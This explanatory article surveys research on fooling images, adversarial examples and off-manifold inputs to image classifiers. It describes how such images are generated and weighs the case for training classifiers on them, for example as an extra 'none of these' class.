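# Fooling and off-manifold images as training data for image classifiers

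## What off-manifold and fooling images are

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as the ten digits or a thousand kinds of object. Developers build one by showing a neural network a large set of labelled photographs and adjusting it until its outputs match the labels. The classifier usually works well on new photographs of the same sort. It also assigns a class, often with near certainty, to static, abstract patterns, and photographs that someone has altered too slightly to see. Most researchers treat this as a fault to repair. Some have also added such images to the training set, under a label they chose, hoping the classifier learns from them where one class ends and another begins.

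### Classifiers, confidence and decision boundaries

A computer stores a colour photograph as a list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). ImageNet has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and at the size most networks use, each is a list of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. MNIST, an older collection of handwritten digits in grey, uses 28 × 28 = 784 numbers per image. Every possible list is a point in pixel space, which has one dimension for each number in the list.

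A classifier is a function from pixel space to probabilities. For K classes the network computes K scores, z₁ to z_K, and turns them into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The class with the highest probability is the classifier's prediction, and that probability is its confidence. A decision boundary is the set of inputs where the top two classes tie and the prediction changes. The formula has no "none of these" option, so the probabilities of the known classes always add up to one, even for an image of static.

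Training reduces a loss, which is a penalty for wrong answers. The usual loss is −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the network gives to the correct class y. It is zero when that probability is one and grows without limit as the probability nears zero. The gradient of the loss gives, for each adjustable number ("weight") in the network, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved a little. Training moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this many thousands of times. The same calculation can also be done for the pixels, with the weights held fixed. It then shows which pixels to brighten or darken to change the network's answer, and several of the methods below rely on it.

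Ordinary training computes the loss only on photographs. The classifier's outputs everywhere else in pixel space are a by-product of fitting those photographs.

### The natural-image manifold

Setting every pixel at random almost always produces static, because real photographs occupy a tiny part of pixel space. Under the manifold hypothesis, this part is also roughly low-dimensional, like a thin curved sheet in a room. Only a few kinds of change to a photograph, such as shifting the camera or dimming the light, produce another photograph. Almost every other change leads off the sheet. The sheet is the natural-image manifold, and an off-manifold image is any input outside it, whether near or far.

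In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) estimated the number of independent directions from the distances between each image and its nearest neighbours. They got 26 to 43 for ImageNet, where each image consists of 150,528 numbers, and 7 to 13 for MNIST. As a check, they ran the estimator on dog pictures from a generator with ten free inputs, and the estimate settled around ten.

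These dimension estimates are less certain than they look, though. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) applied eight estimators to MNIST's images of the digit 1 and got values from 8 to 85. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (2022) found that common image collections look more like several separate manifolds of different dimensions than like a single one. Real images also seem to lie near a manifold rather than exactly on it. *Polynomial Denoisers on the Image Manifold* (2026) notes this but assumes for its proofs that they lie exactly on it. Pope and colleagues admit that nobody can be sure a given collection is a sample from a manifold at all.

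Training on off-manifold images is complicated by the lack of an exact test for whether a picture that looks like a photograph lies on the manifold. Researchers use approximations instead. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and rebuilds it, and treated the images it can rebuild as the manifold. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, measured how densely training images cluster around the picture in the classifier's last hidden layer, the final stage of processing before the scores. A third approach is to train a model of the images themselves and use the probability it assigns to a new one. This can fail badly, as *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) showed when models trained on photographs of dogs,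 trucks and horses gave higher likelihood to pictures of house numbers than to photographs like those they were trained on. An exact check is possible only where the researcher has invented the data, as in *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), where every data point lies on a sphere of known radius. The lack of an exact test matters a good deal for faintly altered photographs, though hardly at all for static.

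### Four kinds of input

Random noise is the simplest kind of off-manifold image, and it is made without using a classifier. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), for instance, drew each colour value of each pixel independently, either from a normal distribution centred on mid-grey or uniformly between zero and full brightness.

A fooling image is made by repeatedly varying a picture and checking the classifier's output until the confidence in some class is high, though people recognise nothing in particular in the result. Older papers call both noise and fooling images "rubbish" examples.

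An adversarial example is a real image that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. People still see what was there before. The best-known method, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, then moves every pixel up or down by the same small amount ε, whichever raises the loss. With ε at a quarter of the brightness range, one of their MNIST networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Feinman and colleagues assumed that such images lie off the manifold, and later experiments tested that assumption.

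The border between these last two kinds is not sharp. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) made large changes to small colour photographs while keeping the classifier's original, correct answer. The pictures turned into coloured noise, but the classifier's confidence stayed at about 100%. A second, separately trained network still recognised 48.5% of them at the largest change. So a search can turn a photograph into something close to a fooling image, and Borji treats the two kinds as ends of one scale of perturbation size.

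The fourth kind is an ordinary photograph of something outside the classifier's list of classes. A doughnut, for example, is not in any of ImageNet's classes, but a photograph of one is as much on the natural-image manifold as any training photograph. Much of the research on rejecting unfamiliar inputs uses such photographs, so its results may not apply to fooling images. An outside image is any image that belongs to none of the classes, which includes noise and fooling images but excludes adversarial examples, because an altered picture of a dog still shows a dog.

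Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) found, in *In or Out?*, that a method can reject unfamiliar photographs well and still fail on simple synthetic images. They collected 5,879 photographs in 64 categories and checked each by hand for ImageNet objects. They also made 17 sets of synthetic images, including plain black, white and grey ones, and ran many rejection methods on both collections. Three methods that compare the network's internal features with those of the training photographs did clearly better on the photographs than a plain confidence threshold, at least with a strong pretrained network. But with at least 21 of the 26 networks, each of the three failed on several of the synthetic sets. With one network trained on ImageNet alone, two of them accepted every black, white and grey image, while the plain threshold accepted none.

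### How fooling images are made

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune introduced the standard methods for making fooling images in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014). They worked mainly with AlexNet, an early deep network trained on ImageNet, and attacked it in three ways.

Two of the three methods use artificial evolution. The program stores the highest-scoring image found so far for each class. At each step it picks one of these images, changes it at random and runs the classifier on the result. If the new image scores higher for any class than the image stored for that class, it replaces the stored image. The program needs only the classifier's output probabilities.

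In the direct version, the program stores and mutates every pixel value separately, starting from random noise. Within 50 generations, this produced static that a digit classifier labeled with 99.99% confidence. The method mostly failed on ImageNet. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence across the 1,000 classes was 21.59%, although 45 classes reached 99%.

In the other version, the program evolves a small pattern-generating network (a compositional pattern-producing network, or CPPN) instead of the pixels themselves. The network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns a colour. Because it is built from functions such as sines and bell curves, its pictures have symmetry and repetition. After 5,000 generations, AlexNet's median confidence on these pictures was 88.11%, compared with 60.3% on real ImageNet photographs and 86.7% on the photographs it classified correctly.

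The third method, gradient ascent, requires access to the network's internals. It starts from the average ImageNet image plus a little noise and adjusts the pixels along the gradient of one class's probability until the network's confidence in that class reaches 99.99%.

Nguyen and colleagues hoped to evolve recognisable pictures, but the results often contain only fragments of the class. The "starfish" has the blue of water and the orange of the animal, and the "baseball" has red stitching on white. An evolved image needs only the features that separate its class from the other 999, not the whole object. Some of the images do look like their class once the viewer knows the label, so what counts as a fooling image depends partly on the viewer. Some of the images also fool more than one network. AlexNet gave the same label to 20.7% of the images evolved against GoogLeNet, which has a different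 design, and this is far more agreement than chance would produce among 1,000 classes.

These experiments are twelve years old, and AlexNet is long obsolete. In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) repeated both evolutionary methods on AlexNet and two later networks, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, the second of which uses the newer transformer design. They also added their own method, SPOOF, which starts from a black image and changes one random pixel value at a time, keeping a change only if it raises the confidence. The median confidences in the intended class were as follows.

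| Network | Direct evolution | Pattern-generating networks | SPOOF |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 25.89% | 90.81% | 96.85% |
| ResNet-50 | 28.67% | 51.62% | 98.02% |
| ViT-B/16 | 95.08% | 79.48% | 99.61% |

The columns are not a fair comparison, since SPOOF had 50,000 tries per class and the other two had 8,000 and 2,000. Still, the newest of the three networks was the easiest to fool with plain pixel noise, and SPOOF needed to change less than 4% of the black image. Models that match pictures with text can also be fooled. In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger and Kun (2023) made single images that score highly for many unrelated captions at once.

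### Why confidence can grow away from the data

Goodfellow and colleagues trace both adversarial and fooling images to the same cause, which is that networks behave too much like linear functions.

Suppose a classifier's score is a weighted sum of the pixels, w·x. Changing every pixel value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by ε × m × n, where n is the number of pixel values and m is the average absolute value of the weights. The increase grows with n, even though no pixel value changes by more than ε. An ImageNet picture has 192 times as many values as an MNIST digit, so if m is the same, the same invisible change raises the score 192 times as much.

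With two classes, softmax reduces to p = 1 / (1 + exp(−s)), where s is the difference between the two scores. In a linear classifier, s is proportional to the distance from the decision boundary. An input where s = 2 gets a confidence of 88%, one twice as far from the boundary gets 98.2%, and one three times as far gets 99.8%. The formula doesn't include the distance to the nearest training photograph, so a point can lie far from all the training photographs and get a higher confidence than any of them.

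Deep networks are built largely from linear pieces because this makes them easier to train, though the networks as a whole are not linear. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved an MNIST digit along a straight line through pixel space, the ten class scores followed nearly straight segments and kept spreading apart even as the image stopped looking like a digit. Nguyen and colleagues give a similar account, in which a classifier divides all of pixel space among its classes, so the region it assigns to "lion" is far larger than the part that contains lions.

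As a test, Goodfellow and colleagues fed a digit classifier 10,000 images of Gaussian noise (pixel values drawn independently from a bell curve) and counted an error whenever any digit got more than 50%. The classifier erred on 98.35% of the images, with an average confidence of 92.8% on those errors. A purely linear softmax classifier erred on 59.8%. An RBF network, whose confidence fades with distance from a stored centre, erred on none, as the explanation predicts. However, RBF networks generalise poorly to new images.

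The 98.35% result came from noise with mean zero, so about half the values were negative. No picture file holds negative brightness, so the test included points outside the range of images a screen could show. Within that range, results are mixed. Direct evolution also began from noise, and it struggled on AlexNet for 20,000 generations. The blank images used by Bitterwolf and colleagues drew low confidence from the networks for which they print results. Feinman and colleagues add that counterexamples published in 2016 had already weakened the linear account of adversarial examples. The evidence still supports the weaker claim that confidence can rise with distance from the data along directions that a search finds easily, though not necessarily along every direction.

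### The labels an off-manifold image can receive

Training on any of these images requires a target answer, which need not be a single class. If the desired probabilities are t₁ to t_K, the loss becomes −(t₁ log p₁ + … + t_K log p_K), which pulls the network's output towards t at that point in pixel space. Goodfellow and colleagues mention three options for t: an additional "rubbish" output, a nearly uniform answer, and a label copied from the nearest real image. Nguyen and colleagues tried the additional output, with mixed results.

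The table shows the five labels that a photograph of a dog could have after someone alters it until the network classifies it as "cat". The last column covers a pattern evolved from scratch to be classified as "cat".

| Label | Training target | The altered dog becomes | The evolved pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class | An additional output, "none of the known classes" | "None of these" | Can carry it |
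| Uniform label | Probability 1/K for each of the K classes | Equally likely to be anything on the list | Can carry it |
| Source image's label | The class of the photograph before the change | "Dog" | Cannot: it has no source photograph |
| Attack's target class | The class the alteration aimed at | "Cat" | Can carry it, though people see no cat |
| Teacher's output | The probabilities that another trained network, the teacher, gives the image | Whatever mixture the teacher returns, say 70% dog and 30% wolf | Can carry it |

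## The case for discarding them, premise by premise

The argument for leaving off-manifold images out of the training set has four premises:

1. People judge a classifier by its answers on natural images.
2. Its behaviour on other inputs does not affect that score.
3. Off-manifold images have no correct label.
4. Fitting them uses up capacity, the limited range of functions that a network of a given size can represent.

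If all four premises hold, training on such images has drawbacks and no benefits, so developers should discard them. The argument is sound for some purposes, but each premise fails under certain conditions, and those conditions determine what the images could be useful for.

### What the classifier is for

Test accuracy is the share of unaltered held-out images that a classifier labels correctly, so only natural images count toward it. A program that sorts family photographs may need only high test accuracy.

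Other uses call for other measures. If someone could alter a speed-limit sign so that a car's classifier reads 45 as 75, the relevant measure is robust accuracy, the share of held-out images that the classifier still gets right under a stated attack. A classifier that takes images from the public will receive some that show none of its classes, and its developer will want to know how reliably it rejects them.

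A classifier's good score on one measure is weak evidence of how well it will do on others. Goodfellow and colleagues easily fooled one kind of digit network with altered digits, though it misclassified only 0.94% of unaltered ones. They compare such classifiers to a Potemkin village, a sham that looks sound only from where the visitors stand. That comparison assumes the developer wanted the classifier to learn what makes a 7 a 7. The network still met the needs of a developer who wanted only a low error rate on ordinary digits.

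### An example with two features

Suppose a network has already reduced every picture to two numbers, x₁ and x₂. Natural images come in two forms, (1, 0) for the positive class and (−1, 0) for the negative class. The classifier gives the positive class the probability

p = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), where σ is the two-class softmax formula,

and w₂ happens to start at 3. For an image with target t, the gradient of the loss with respect to w₂ is (p − t)x₂. Since x₂ is zero in every natural image, this gradient is always zero, and w₂ stays at 3 however long training lasts.

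Suppose training stops when w₁ reaches 4. The classifier then gives (1, 0) a probability of 0.98 and (−1, 0) a probability of 0.02, so its test accuracy is 100%. It does badly off the manifold. The point (1, −2) has the first feature of a positive image, but its score is 4 − 6 = −2, which gives a probability of 0.12 and the wrong class. The point (0, 5) is a fooling image because it has no trace of either class, yet its score is 15 and its probability is within a millionth of 1.

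Adding (0, 5) to the training set with a target of 0.5 has no effect on w₁, because the point's x₁ is zero. The gradient for w₂ is 5(σ(5w₂) − 0.5), which is zero only when w₂ is zero, so training drives w₂ from 3 to 0.

| Measure | Before (w₂ = 3) | After (w₂ = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy on (1, 0) and (−1, 0) | 100% | 100% |
| Robust accuracy when an attacker can shift x₂ by up to 2 | 0% | 100% |
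| Confidence on the fooling image (0, 5) | almost 100% | 50% |

One outside image fixed both faults without changing test accuracy. A developer who cares only about test accuracy could have left it out.

The result changes if natural images vary in x₂ as well. Suppose x₂ is uniformly distributed between −3 and 3, independently of the class, which still depends on whether x₁ is 1 or −1. The developer has just two training images, (1, 1) from the positive class and (−1, −1) from the negative class, so the two features agree by accident. The training loss depends only on w₁ + w₂, so if both weights start at zero, they stay equal as they grow. The classifier then goes by the sign of x₁ + x₂. It misclassifies positive images with x₂ below −1 and negative images with x₂ above 1, which is a third of each class, so test accuracy is 67%. The point (1, −2) is one of the errors, and this time it is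 an ordinary test image.

The point (0, 5) is still an outside image, because no natural image has x₁ = 0 or x₂ = 5. Adding it with the target 0.5 keeps w₂ close to zero while the two training images increase w₁. Once w₁ is more than three times w₂, the classifier labels every test image correctly, raising test accuracy from 67% to 100%.

So an off-manifold image can raise test accuracy only if it constrains a direction in which natural images vary and which the training photographs haven't already constrained. This gives some reason to expect small gains. If photographs vary in only a few dozen of the directions in pixel space, as Pope and colleagues estimated, an off-manifold image picked without care will mostly constrain directions in which no test photograph varies. The manifold probably curves, so different photographs vary in different directions, and the odds are somewhat better than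 that estimate suggests. A large training set also leaves fewer accidental correlations to correct, so any gain in accuracy should be easiest to find where photographs are scarce.

The target also has to be right. A target of 0.5 worked because x₂ was irrelevant. If the true class were instead the sign of x₁ + x₂, the classifier trained on two images would have been right every time, and adding (0, 5) with the target 0.5 would have made it wrong on a third of the test images. The two training images fit both rules equally well, so the label for (0, 5) added information that the photographs did not contain and that could have been false. A larger feature model by Lee and colleagues, built to explain training with uniform labels, depends on the same kind of assumption about which features are useful.

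### What correct labels outside the data can teach

Learning theory has a sharper version of this point. In active learning, the program chooses which examples someone should label, usually from a pool of real, unlabelled ones. With membership queries, it can instead construct any input and ask for its label.

*On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) compares programs that can request labels only for real examples with programs that can request them for any point. It counts errors only on the natural distribution, as test accuracy does. In one case, the real examples lie along a curve in a plane, and a straight line separates one of them from the rest. With 1,000 examples, a program that can ask only about points on the curve may need close to 1,000 labels to find the separated one, because each "no" rules out a single candidate.

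A program that can leave the curve needs far fewer labels. It can, for example, draw a square around the points and request labels for the four corners. If two neighbouring corners get different labels, the line crosses the edge between them, and the program can find the crossing by repeatedly halving the edge, requesting a label for each midpoint and keeping the half that contains the crossing. Two crossings determine the line. For 1,000 points spaced evenly round a circle, a few dozen labels are enough. In general, to bring the error rate below ε, the program confined to the pool needs a number of labels that grows like 1/ε, while the one with free choice needs a number that grows only like the logarithm of 1/ε.

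This is a very strong counterexample to the claim that inputs outside the data are irrelevant to performance on it, but its conditions are strict. Every answer must be correct, and the speed-up depends on knowing that the boundary is a straight line, which ties the labels off the curve to the labels on it. Wang and Dughmi also consider a classifier that says "yes" between two unknown points on a line and "no" everywhere else. Free questions bring no such speed-up there, because the "yes" stretch can be arbitrarily short and a "no" elsewhere hardly narrows down where it is. They offer only a conjecture about which kinds of classifier benefit, and they do not study neural networks.

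### Asking people for the label

Correct answers are easy to get when another program defines them. In 1990 Baum and Lang trained networks to imitate a target network, which could label any input. Ordinary training on random examples worked for a small target with 20 inputs. For larger targets, it stalled after 150 hours of computing, with networks that fitted only 90% of their training data, but learning by queries succeeded.

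Two years later, Baum and Lang had people label the images instead of a target network. They wanted a linear classifier to tell two handwritten digits apart, such as 5 and 7. Their method started with one image of each digit and searched the straight line between them in pixel space for the point where the label changes. Almost every image on that line is off the manifold because it mixes faint versions of both digits.

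The experiment became the standard warning against synthetic queries. Settles (2010) writes in *Active Learning Literature Survey* that many of the generated images contained no recognisable symbol, only meaningless hybrids. Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997) report in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* that people answered very inconsistently about a blur midway between a 5 and a 7, which fits psychological findings on how people draw the boundaries of concepts.

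*Learning Using Local Membership Queries* (Bary, 2015) quotes the original, which describes a slightly different procedure. Baum and Lang expected people to make mistakes if they had to type a label for each image flashed on a screen, so they let people scan through the mixtures with a mouse and click on one that seemed "right at the edge of recognizability". People were therefore marking the decision boundary, which is arguably harder than naming a picture.

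The query method did worse than three methods that learned from additional real digits. It also did worse than a much simpler rule, which put the boundary halfway between the two starting images, at right angles to the line joining them. It beat only a randomly tilted boundary through the midpoint.

Bary objects that the task was unnatural and that the query method got no additional real digits, while its three trained competitors did. Both objections are fair, but the second does not explain why the query method also lost to the halfway rule, which used the same two images and no human help. In that comparison, using people's answers gave worse results than using none. Baum and Lang suggested that finding the boundary pattern was beyond human competence.

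Many researchers gave up on synthetic queries and had their programs choose from real examples instead, which in effect discards off-manifold inputs. Settles describes an exception in which the labels came from a laboratory. A robot designed its own experiments on yeast, each combining a mutant with a growth medium, and the label was whether the yeast thrived. Its choices cut the cost of materials to a third of that of running the cheapest experiment first, and to a hundredth of that of choosing experiments at random. The inputs were as synthetic as Baum and Lang's digits, but the robot could get a definite label by running the experiment, and no comparable test settles whether a blur is a 5.

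### Missing labels, wrong labels and copied labels

Angluin and colleagues responded to the failure by allowing the answer "I don't know". One of their models formalizes the case for discarding inputs that get this answer by letting the finished classifier label them in any way. They reason that if a person could not classify a blurry image, the classifier's answer to it does not matter.

They also describe an alternative, which Frazier and colleagues proposed in 1994, where the program has to learn where the "don't know" region lies as well as where the two classes lie. An image classifier with an extra class has the same task. One model treats "I don't know" as a gap in the data, while the other treats it as a fact worth learning. The choice between them depends on whether anyone will use the classifier on blurs, which is not a mathematical question.

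Wrong answers can be harder to learn from than missing ones. Angluin and colleagues constructed a learning problem in which the number of questions needed when some answers may be false grows faster than any polynomial in the number needed when those answers are missing instead. In their setup, an adversary places the false answers where they do the most harm, so the result shows what can happen in bad cases and doesn't predict how image classifiers will behave. Still, it counts against labeling an off-manifold image just because the training program requires a label.

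Copying the label of a real photograph is an easy and usually correct way to label images very close to it. Goodfellow and colleagues describe adversarial training as a form of active learning in which the program requests labels for new points and a simple rule copies them from nearby points. They justify the copying on the grounds that people would still see the same thing in the changed image. Most MNIST pixels are either ink or blank, so a change of a quarter of the brightness range leaves a digit readable. For photographs with 256 brightness levels, a change smaller than one level is finer than the file can record, so it can hardly alter what the photograph shows.

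Theorists arrived at a similar compromise. In 2012 Awasthi and colleagues proposed limiting queries to inputs close to a real training example, hoping that people could still make sense of them. Bary studied the smallest such change, flipping one yes-or-no feature of an example, and proved that these queries let a program efficiently learn a family of logical formulas that it could not learn efficiently from examples alone. The proof relies on certain assumptions about the data and the widely used assumption that decision trees are hard to learn, and it applies to strings of binary features, not pictures.

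Copying the original image's label works less well as the change to the image grows, because the picture eventually stops showing what it did. Copying labels also doesn't help with evolved patterns.

### What people see in fooling images

People may be able to label fooling images after all. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) reports eight experiments, most with 200 participants each. The researchers told participants that a machine had named some pictures and asked them to guess the names. Several of the experiments used 48 of the patterns that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved to fool AlexNet.

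People chose AlexNet's label over a random label from the other 47 images 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They also did better than chance when the alternative was AlexNet's own second choice, for example "pretzel" against "bagel" for a round golden blob. In another version, they saw all 48 labels at once and answered "What is this?" In that version, 90% of participants matched AlexNet more often than chance, and 81% did so even for eight images of coloured static.

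Those last percentages are easy to misread, as Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, pointed out. They count people who beat chance, by however little. With 48 images and 48 labels, guessing gives one match on average, so anyone with two matches counted as agreeing with the machine. By this method, a group of blindfolded participants would show 45% agreement. Dujmović and colleagues recalculated the results as the average share of images on which a person and AlexNet agreed:

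| Zhou and Firestone's experiment | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet's label or a random one | 74% | 50% |
| AlexNet's first or second choice | 62% | 50% |
| 48 labels, guess the machine's answer | 10% | 2% |
| 48 labels, "What is this?" | 10% | 2% |
| Eight images of static | 29% | 12.5% |

Each of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels agreed with AlexNet on fewer than half of the images. When they had to guess AlexNet's answer, agreement on 21 of the 48 images was at or below chance. A few images raised the average, including one labeled "chainlink fence" that does look like one.

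Dujmović and colleagues then ran five experiments of their own. In one, they replaced the random alternatives with labels that shared an obvious feature with the picture. For example, AlexNet classified an image with a glowing orange curve as "volcano", and people could choose between volcano, missile, table lamp and lighter. On average, people agreed with AlexNet 28.5% of the time, compared with 49.8% when the alternatives were random and 25% expected from guessing. It seems that people had been using colour and shape to eliminate implausible labels, and could do little more.

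People's agreement with the network also depended heavily on which images were used. For ten classes, the researchers compared the evolved image that people found most like its class with the one they found least like it. The network was equally confident about both sets, but people agreed with it well above chance on the first set and below chance on the second. When the researchers made new static images by following the gradient of AlexNet or the later ResNet-18, agreement fell to chance, and no single image produced above-chance agreement.

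Their last experiment used 20 images to which at least nine of ten networks gave the same label. When the choices included the tempting alternatives, two networks picked at random agreed on the label more than 90% of the time, while a network and a person agreed about 10% of the time. People agreed with one another more than they agreed with the networks.

The reply is convincing on the question that matters for training, because people would not give most of these images the network's label unless the only other options were a few implausible ones. Still, Zhou and Firestone showed that the label is often not arbitrary, and some patterns contain features of their class. Both studies are several years old and used convolutional networks, an older design than the transformer that Gupta and colleagues fooled, so the exact percentages may not carry over to current classifiers.

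Zhou and Firestone point out that a cloud can look like a dog without looking as if it *is* a dog. People can express that difference, but an ordinary classifier has to pick a label from its list, and so did the participants. A pattern of red stitches on white belongs to none of ImageNet's thousand classes, so the original premise, that fooling images have no correct label, holds for that list. But "not a baseball" and "none of these" are both true of the pattern, and once the classifier has an output for "none of these", most fooling images do have a correct label. The uniform label is harder to defend as a description of the picture. It would mean that the stitches are as likely to be a goldfish as a baseball, so it is better understood as an instruction to the classifier to be undecided.

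A mixture halfway between a 5 and a 7 is still hard to label, because people can't say which digit it is and may not agree that it is neither.

### Whether they use up capacity

Training on outside images does take capacity away from classifying natural ones, as the two-feature classifier shows. In the earlier version, where the natural images are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), we can add the outside image (5, 0) with a target of 0.5. This image lies along x₁, the one direction the classifier needs. The score w₁x₁ can't rise between −1 and 1 and then return to zero at 5, so training has to compromise. If all three images count equally, w₁ settles near 0.16. The classifier still puts both natural images in the right class, but its confidence falls to only 54%, and it gives the outside image 68% instead of the target 50%.

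A network with a few hidden units, which are intermediate values between input and score, could fit all three. Goodfellow and colleagues make the same point about altered images. A network with one large enough hidden layer can give a constant answer around each training image while giving different images different answers, which a linear classifier can't do. However, training isn't guaranteed to find the right weights.

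Whether using up capacity matters therefore depends on how much the network has to spare. Goodfellow and colleagues warn that adversarial training harms a model that already fits its data poorly, and they enlarged their own digit network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer to get the full benefit. Later work has measured this need for extra capacity on photographs. The enlarged network is also evidence against the premise, because the capacity that the altered digits took up had not been helping it classify natural ones. With ordinary training, it misclassified 1.14% of unaltered test digits, compared with 0.94% for the smaller network, because it overfitted, learning chance features of the training digits.

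## Fooling images as an extra class

Training a classifier on junk so that it will reject junk is an old idea. Bromley and Denker (1993), in *Improving Rejection Performance on Handwritten Digits by Training with "Rubbish"*, applied it to a digit reader two decades before Nguyen and colleagues evolved their fooling images. A digit reader might need such training to sort mail, because the digits of a handwritten ZIP code are not in separate boxes. The machine has to work out where each digit starts and ends, and a bad cut produces half an 8 or two digits run together. A patent on reading such codes, *Character recognition method employing non-character recognizer*, describes a neural network that contains several character recognisers and at least one non-character recogniser. Vasconcelos (1995) also worked on getting networks to reject "spurious" patterns.

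Unlike the accidental junk in a sorting office, a fooling image comes from a search against a particular network, and an attacker can repeat the search after the network has changed. A network easily learns to reject the junk it trained on, but getting it to reject the results of a new search is much harder.

### How an extra output changes the classifier

An extra class gives the classifier one more score, so softmax divides the probability among K + 1 outputs. Goodfellow and colleagues describe the traditional version, in which the extra score is a constant. The classifier then predicts "none of these" whenever every other score falls below that constant, so training on junk images has to lower the scores of all the known classes. Nguyen and colleagues treated fooling images as an ordinary class, whose output has its own weights and can therefore also respond to features that the junk images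 share.

Among the original classes, training mostly affects the one that the fooling image imitates. The gradient of the loss with respect to a score z_k is p_k − t_k, where p_k is the network's probability for class k and t_k is the target. Suppose the network gives an image 99% for "starfish" and 0.1% for the new "none of these" class, with the rest spread thinly over the other classes. The gradient is 0.99 for the starfish score and −0.999 for the new class's score. A training step therefore lowers the starfish score, raises the new class's score by almost the same amount, and barely changes the others. Once the network gives the image 99% for "none of these", no gradient is larger than 0.01 in magnitude, so further training on that image has little effect, and further progress requires an image that still fools the network.

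Allowing a network to reject every class doesn't help much alone. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the softmax on their digit network with ten separate yes-or-no outputs, so that it could reject all ten digits. It still assigned a probability above 50% to some digit on 68% of noise images, compared with 98.35% under softmax. Its training had not penalised classifying noise as a digit.

### Fool, add, retrain

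Nguyen and colleagues supplied that penalty in a loop:

1. Train a network on the ordinary images.
2. Evolve patterns that fool it, using pattern-generating networks.
3. Add a sample of the patterns to the training set as class n + 1, where n is the number of ordinary classes, and train a new network on everything.
4. Evolve patterns against the new network, add a sample of them to the same class, and train again.

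One extra class is enough for any number of rounds, because the images that fool later networks also belong to none of the original classes. Half of the images in each sample came from the last generation of evolution and half from the first, so the class also contained patterns that evolution had barely shaped.

On MNIST, they started with 6,000 patterns from 300 runs of evolution, which matched the size of the other classes, and added 1,000 in each later round until they had trained 15 networks. Their paper reports that evolution still produced many patterns with 99.99% confidence after the first retraining, and that repeating the process didn't help. The medians in the *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* are less uniform than that suggests. These are seven of the 15 networks:

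| Network | Images in the fooling class | Median confidence on new fooling images | Error on ordinary held-out digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 99.99% | 0.94% |
| 2 | 6,000 | 97.42% | 0.87% |
| 4 | 8,000 | 72.52% | 0.83% |
| 5 | 9,000 | 97.55% | 0.96% |
| 7 | 11,000 | 76.13% | 0.98% |
| 8 | 12,000 | 99.96% | 1.01% |
| 15 | 19,000 | 99.15% | 0.95% |

The median dropped for the fourth and seventh networks, but it was above 97% again for the next network each time. The dips may be due to chance, since each row describes a single trained network. By the fifteenth network, fooling images made up 24% of the training set, and evolution still reached a median of 99.15% in its usual 200 generations. The error on ordinary digits stayed between 0.83% and 1.01%, a difference of 18 digits in 10,000, with no trend.

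The result was different on ImageNet, where Nguyen and colleagues put 9,000 patterns in a 1,001st class and trained a new AlexNet on the enlarged set, which took about ten days. When they evolved patterns against the new network for the same 5,000 generations, the median confidence was 11.7%, down from 88.1%. They also tried a defence without retraining, in which a pattern had to fool the average of three networks of different designs. With this defence, the median still reached 65.2% after only 4,000 generations.

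The size of the new class mattered. The fooling class was about seven times as large as an ordinary ImageNet class, which has about 1,300 photographs. Nguyen and colleagues report that retraining without this imbalance did not prevent fooling, though they give no figures for that version. One likely reason is that a network's probabilities reflect how common each class was in its training data. If a picture fits "starfish" and "fooling image" equally well, a network trained on seven times as many fooling images as starfish will give "fooling image" seven times the probability. This can't be the whole explanation, because over-representing the class did not help the digit networks.

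The extra class did not hurt accuracy on photographs. The retrained network misclassified 42.6% of the ordinary validation images, the same as the original. Its error was 41.0% on a validation set that also included 2,000 fooling images. That figure would be expected if it recognised nearly all of them, since 42.6% of 50,000 photographs is 21,300 errors, and 21,300 out of 52,000 is 41.0%. A developer who saw only the 41.0% figure might have thought that the fooling images had improved the classifier.

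Nguyen and colleagues suspect that ImageNet gave the better result because evolved patterns are easier to tell from photographs than from handwritten digits, which are simple strokes on a plain background. Another possible reason is that fooling images transfer less well between digit networks. When Nguyen and colleagues compared pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting weights, the second network gave the same label to 64.4% of the patterns that fooled the first on ImageNet, but to only 46% on MNIST, even though MNIST has just ten labels. Patterns that fool one digit network are therefore a poor guide to another's weak points.

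### "Not an object" or "made by this generator"

The drop on ImageNet may have occurred because the network learned that the patterns show no object, or because it learned to spot pictures made by a pattern-generating network. We would expect the network to reject junk images from other sources only in the first case.

Nguyen and colleagues tested this with 70 pictures of recognisable things from PicBreeder, a website where visitors breed pictures by picking the ones they like. PicBreeder uses the same kind of pattern-generating network. The retrained network put 45 of the 70 in the fooling class, although it had never trained on a PicBreeder picture.

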